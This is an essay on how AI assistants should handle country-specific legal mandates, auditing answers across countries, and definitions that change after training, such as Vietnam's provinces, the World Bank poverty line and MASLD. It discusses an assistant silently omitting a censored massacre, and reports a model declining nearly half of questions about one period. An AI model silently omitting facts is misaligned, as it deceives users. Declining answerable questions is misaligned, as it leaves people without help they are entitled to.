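I think answers should follow local rules on laws, statuses and conventions, but not on facts. A parliament can decide what is legal in its territory, who is married and how to count the unemployed, but it can't decide who won a foreign election. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial creates no conflict, because an honest assistant would never deny the Holocaust anyway. A law conflicts with honesty only when it requires a false statement or forbids a true one.

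### Four ways to respond to a mandate

Suppose a government forbids any mention of a massacre that its soldiers committed in a town, and a user in that country asks what happened there. The developer could have the assistant refuse the question, answer with a notice that something is missing, or leave the massacre out without saying so. The developer could also withdraw from the country.

Silent compliance is the worst of these. A fluent history of the town that omits the massacre deceives the user, even if every sentence in it is true, and gives them no reason to look further.

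A refusal is more honest, as long as the assistant gives the real reason. If it says "I can't discuss this because of a legal restriction in your country," the user learns that there is something to find. An assistant that says "I don't discuss politics" hides the restriction, and its statement is false if it discusses politics elsewhere. Refusing also withholds whatever the law would have allowed the assistant to say.

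Disclosing the omission usually serves users best, because they get the lawful part of the answer and know that it is incomplete. Google's Chinese search engine, launched in 2006, displayed a notice when it had removed results. But a notice can't reveal much, and some governments may forbid the notice too. Developers also can't disclose omissions they don't know about, which can happen if the training data was filtered.

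In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese results and sent users to its Hong Kong site, which the Chinese authorities could block. Withdrawing keeps a company out of the deception and may put pressure on the government. But users also lose help with medicine, schoolwork and everything else, and may turn to a local service that omits more and discloses less, so a developer shouldn't leave over a few omissions that it can openly disclose. Leaving is better if the law requires the assistant to state falsehoods on important matters, or to conceal that it is censoring them.

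If a developer changes an answer to comply with a country's law, it should limit the change to that country. Social media companies already do this by blocking a post in one country and leaving it up elsewhere. The refusals that the Oversight Board found in Australia had no such limit.

### A country-swap test

Outsiders can check for such differences by asking the same question many times and changing only the user's apparent country. The test should include questions that depend on place ("Is this legal here?"), questions that don't ("Who won the 2020 US election?") and disputed ones ("Which country is Srinagar in?"). Researchers would split each answer into factual claims, then count the pairs of answers in which one contradicts the other or leaves out one of its main claims.

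Some of those differences will be chance. Lotz and her colleagues got conflicting answers from America.gov in different states, but Lotz also got conflicting answers herself within a day. The researchers should therefore subtract the rate at which answers differ within one country:

$$E = d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}$$

If 30 per cent of pairs from different countries disagree about Srinagar, compared with 12 per cent of pairs from the same country, then $E$ is 18 percentage points. Contradictions and omissions need separate scores. Contradictions should be no more common between countries than within them, even on legal questions, because "Ontario allows it" and "Japan forbids it" can both be true. Omissions may reasonably vary between countries on legal questions, since a user in Tokyo doesn't need to know Ontario's law, but they shouldn't vary on who won an election.

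A second version of the test keeps the user in one place and changes the country the question is about, as the Oversight Board did. Because real countries differ in many ways, a fair test of a label such as "terrorism" would describe the same invented attack each time and change only the nationalities of the attackers and victims. Researchers should repeat both versions in several languages, because DeepSeek's ratings of Xi changed with the language.

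OpenAI's promise is specific enough to test. If ChatGPT gives users in two countries different facts about the same event, and neither answer includes a notice, the company has broken its promise.

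## What happens when a definition changes after a model was trained?

A country-swap test can't catch an error that an assistant makes everywhere. If an official body changes a definition after a developer has collected a model's training text, the model will keep giving the old definition to users in every country. A model may also give the old definition when its training text covers the change.

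Models can know that a definition has changed and still mostly answer with the old one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed every postal address in the country. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. But when asked about an old address with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11 per cent of the time. Adding a date after the reform to the question raised this to as much as 100 per cent.

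Where the date appears also seems to matter. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, the researchers put the current date in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation, but 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. When the researchers put the date in the question and let the models reason first, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. The two results differ in both the date's position and the reasoning, so the position may not explain all of the improvement.

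### Why models keep the old version

When a model gives an outdated definition, the most likely reason is that the old version is more common in its training text. Pages from before a change use the old definition, and hardly anyone corrects them. Suppose 9,000 pages put a town in its old province and 1,000 put it in the new one. A model that reproduces those frequencies will name the old province 90 per cent of the time. But if 200 of the pages mention a date after the reform, and 190 of those use the new province, the model should name the new province 95 per cent of the time when a question includes such a date.

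Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed how misleading that date can be for a particular source. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity:

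$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and 10 if it does only as well as guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

The training data for RedPajama, one of these models, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newest releases still contain a lot of old text. Software that removes duplicates missed many of the old versions, often because they differed slightly from one another.

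Those models are several years old, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) found similar gaps in some newer ones. It used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the event dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse. Grok 4's answers got worse for events after late 2024, which fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. The drop for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came at September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, at February 2023 and December 2024. It declined nearly half the questions about the period in between, so the first drop may partly reflect training to decline questions rather than missing data. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much, since GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

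Models don't always favour the older version, though. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and the models did better on the older answers. But in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), when a question named an older guideline by year, models were only 25 to 54 per cent as accurate as they were on current guidelines. So a model that gives outdated advice today may still be unreliable on what doctors recommended in 2015.

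### The World Bank's new poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 a day to $3.00. These are international dollars, which adjust for differences in the cost of living between countries. The Bank bases the line on the median of the poverty lines that low-income countries set for themselves. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the median among 23 countries was Burkina Faso's $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

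Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the figures needed to split up the increase:

| Change | Line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Old line, in 2017 prices | $2.15 |
| US inflation of 11 per cent from 2017 to 2021 | $2.38 |
| New data on how prices compare between countries | $2.46 |
| New national lines, and changes in which countries count as low-income | $3.00 |

New price data therefore explain 31 of the 85 cents, and new national lines explain most of the other 54. World Bank economists say these national lines rose because countries, mostly in West Africa, had improved their surveys, not because governments had become more ambitious. The improved surveys found that households consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded, especially of non-food items, which raised the estimated cost of basic needs.

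New surveys also changed the estimates of what poor people consume, and this reduced the count. India's new survey asks about perishable food over the past week instead of the past month, which people remember better, and it recorded higher consumption. For 2024, the Bank's old data and old line gave 692 million people in extreme poverty. With the new data and a line that had only kept up with inflation, Our World in Data calculates, there would have been about 540 million. The $3.00 line raised that to 817 million:

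$$692 - 152 + 277 = 817$$

The estimate for 2022 rose from 713 to 838 million, a net increase of 125 million. According to an Indian government factsheet reported by Outlook Business, the new line would have added 226 million people without India's revised survey data, which implies that those data reduced the increase by about 101 million.

The update made nobody poorer, and according to the new figures the poorest people were slightly better off than the Bank had thought. An AI answer containing the claim "extreme poverty rose by 125 million in June 2025" would present a change in method as a real increase in poverty.

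A model can also update one half of a statistic but not the other. Mappr's *Mapped* (2026), a web page about the World Bank's figures, states that 847 million people live on less than $2.15 a day. The World Bank (2026) did estimate 847 million for 2024, but at the $3.00 poverty line. Mappr's own regional counts add up to only about 455 million. An assistant could easily make the same mistake by taking the line from its training and the count from a web search. Some official summaries make this more likely by leaving out the line, as the headline text of the World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025) does when it gives a count of 831 million. Both numbers in Mappr's sentence are official figures, so checking them separately wouldn't reveal the error.

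### A new name for fatty liver disease

In 2023 an international group of liver specialists replaced the term non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD). "Steatotic" also means fatty, but many of the specialists thought the old words stigmatised patients.

The criteria changed along with the name. NAFLD meant fat in the liver without heavy drinking or another known cause. MASLD also requires at least one metabolic risk factor, such as excess weight, diabetes or high blood pressure. In 2020 another group had proposed a third term, MAFLD, which requires metabolic problems but allows heavy drinking. For three people with fat in their livers and no other liver disease, the terms give different results:

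| Patient | NAFLD | MAFLD (2020) | MASLD (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes and drinks little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has no metabolic risk factor and drinks little | Yes | No | No |
| Man with diabetes who drinks 350 g of alcohol a week | No | Yes | No |

The 2023 scheme has a separate category, MetALD, for the third patient. Most people with NAFLD also meet the criteria for MASLD, so writing "MASLD, formerly called NAFLD" is usually harmless. But it would be wrong for the second patient, whose fatty liver doesn't meet those criteria. An assistant looking for treatment research should search for both names, because trials from before 2023 used the old one.

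### What happens when a model gets the definition

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied words that a document defines in its own way. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions that depend on such definitions, using real contracts and invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Models answered with and without the definition. A model that missed a redefinition is in much the same position as one answering without the definition, though the study didn't look at changes over time.

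When the models weren't given the definition, they made the most errors on familiar words with a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent for invented words and 4.2 per cent for words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the same pattern with more errors, which were hard to detect from its answers. It got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of those 229 it repeated the same wrong answer in ten further attempts. On redefined words, its stated confidence identified errors no better than chance.

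Adding the source's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. When the model wrote its own definition instead, accuracy was only 71 per cent, so asking a model to define its terms before answering does not replace looking them up.

Real contracts were harder. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the definition raised its accuracy only from 79 to 84 per cent, because this fixed 163 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of a contract that the model couldn't see. Some of the questions were also faulty. Models had drafted most of the questions and their answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 questions, mostly disputed ones, and found that the source clearly supported the answer key for only 10.

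Models can also recognise a change in a medical guideline without fully applying it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases and was clinically correct in 91.6 per cent, but fully applied the change in only 77.9 per cent. Another model scored the answers, though two clinicians who assessed 300 answers also found a large gap.

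Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, failed to apply the change fully in 41.5 per cent of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent. Other errors included leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of the recommendation. Telling the model to prioritise the revision reduced outdated content to 4.3 per cent but didn't significantly increase how often it applied the change fully.

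### How to look up a definition

An assistant with web search can avoid many of these errors if it works in this order:

1. Notice that somebody could have revised the term. Since a model's confidence is a poor signal, the developer should have it search for certain kinds of term by default, such as poverty lines, diagnoses and administrative areas. Some of those searches will be unnecessary.
2. Find the current text, preferably from the body that issued it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news. Failure to find the right source caused over 70 per cent of the errors. Accuracy also fell sharply when a question contained a false detail, so a search for "number of people below $2.15 in 2026" is risky. The assistant should search for the current line first.
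3. Date the text. The Bank published the figure of 847 million in March 2026, but it describes 2024 and uses a line in 2021 prices. A rule can also be in force before most agencies apply it, like the US race categories of 2024.
4. Check that the figures belong to one series. Between 2011–12 and 2022–23, poverty in India fell from 16.2 to 2.3 per cent on the old line, or from 27.1 to 5.3 per cent on the new one. Combining the first figure of one series with the last of the other would give a false trend. Even within one series, surveys may differ. Himanshu (2025), in *The World Bank's revision of its poverty estimates is befuddling*, questions whether India's latest survey is comparable with earlier ones, although the Bank adjusted the older figures.
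5. State the version. The World Bank's *Poverty* page gives 811 million people in extreme poverty for 2026, while the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million, probably from an earlier release.

An answer could then be:

> About 811 million people live in extreme poverty in 2026, defined as living on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, by the World Bank's latest estimate. The line was $2.15 until June 2025, so older published figures aren't comparable. The Bank has recalculated earlier years at the new line.

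### When the newest text is worse

The same steps would lead an assistant to the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism, which is less accurate than the old one. The date shows which text an institution currently endorses, but an assistant has to look at why the text changed to judge whether the new version is better. The World Bank published its new data and calculations, whereas the CDC had no new evidence. Even a well-documented update can contain mistakes, and the Bank had to correct an error in the 2026 estimates it released in March.

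Always using the latest text is the best policy for official decisions that create a status. Someone posting a parcel in Vietnam needs the new province in the address, even if they preferred the old boundaries. The policy is also easy to automate. But for findings of fact, it lets whoever controls an official website change an assistant's answers overnight.

Freezing a trusted version of a definition keeps out later changes made for bad reasons, and researchers often need a fixed version to measure a trend. But a frozen text soon goes out of date, and somebody has to decide when to replace it. A developer that froze the whole CDC site in October 2025 would have kept the better page on autism but missed every legitimate update since. Freezing single pages blocks fewer legitimate updates, but it requires staff who notice when a page has changed for bad reasons.

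Reporting the change is most useful when the user may remember the old version, as with the poverty line. But it makes answers longer, and someone who only wants an address in Vietnam doesn't need the history of its provinces. If the change is to a finding of fact, the assistant still has to say which version the evidence supports.
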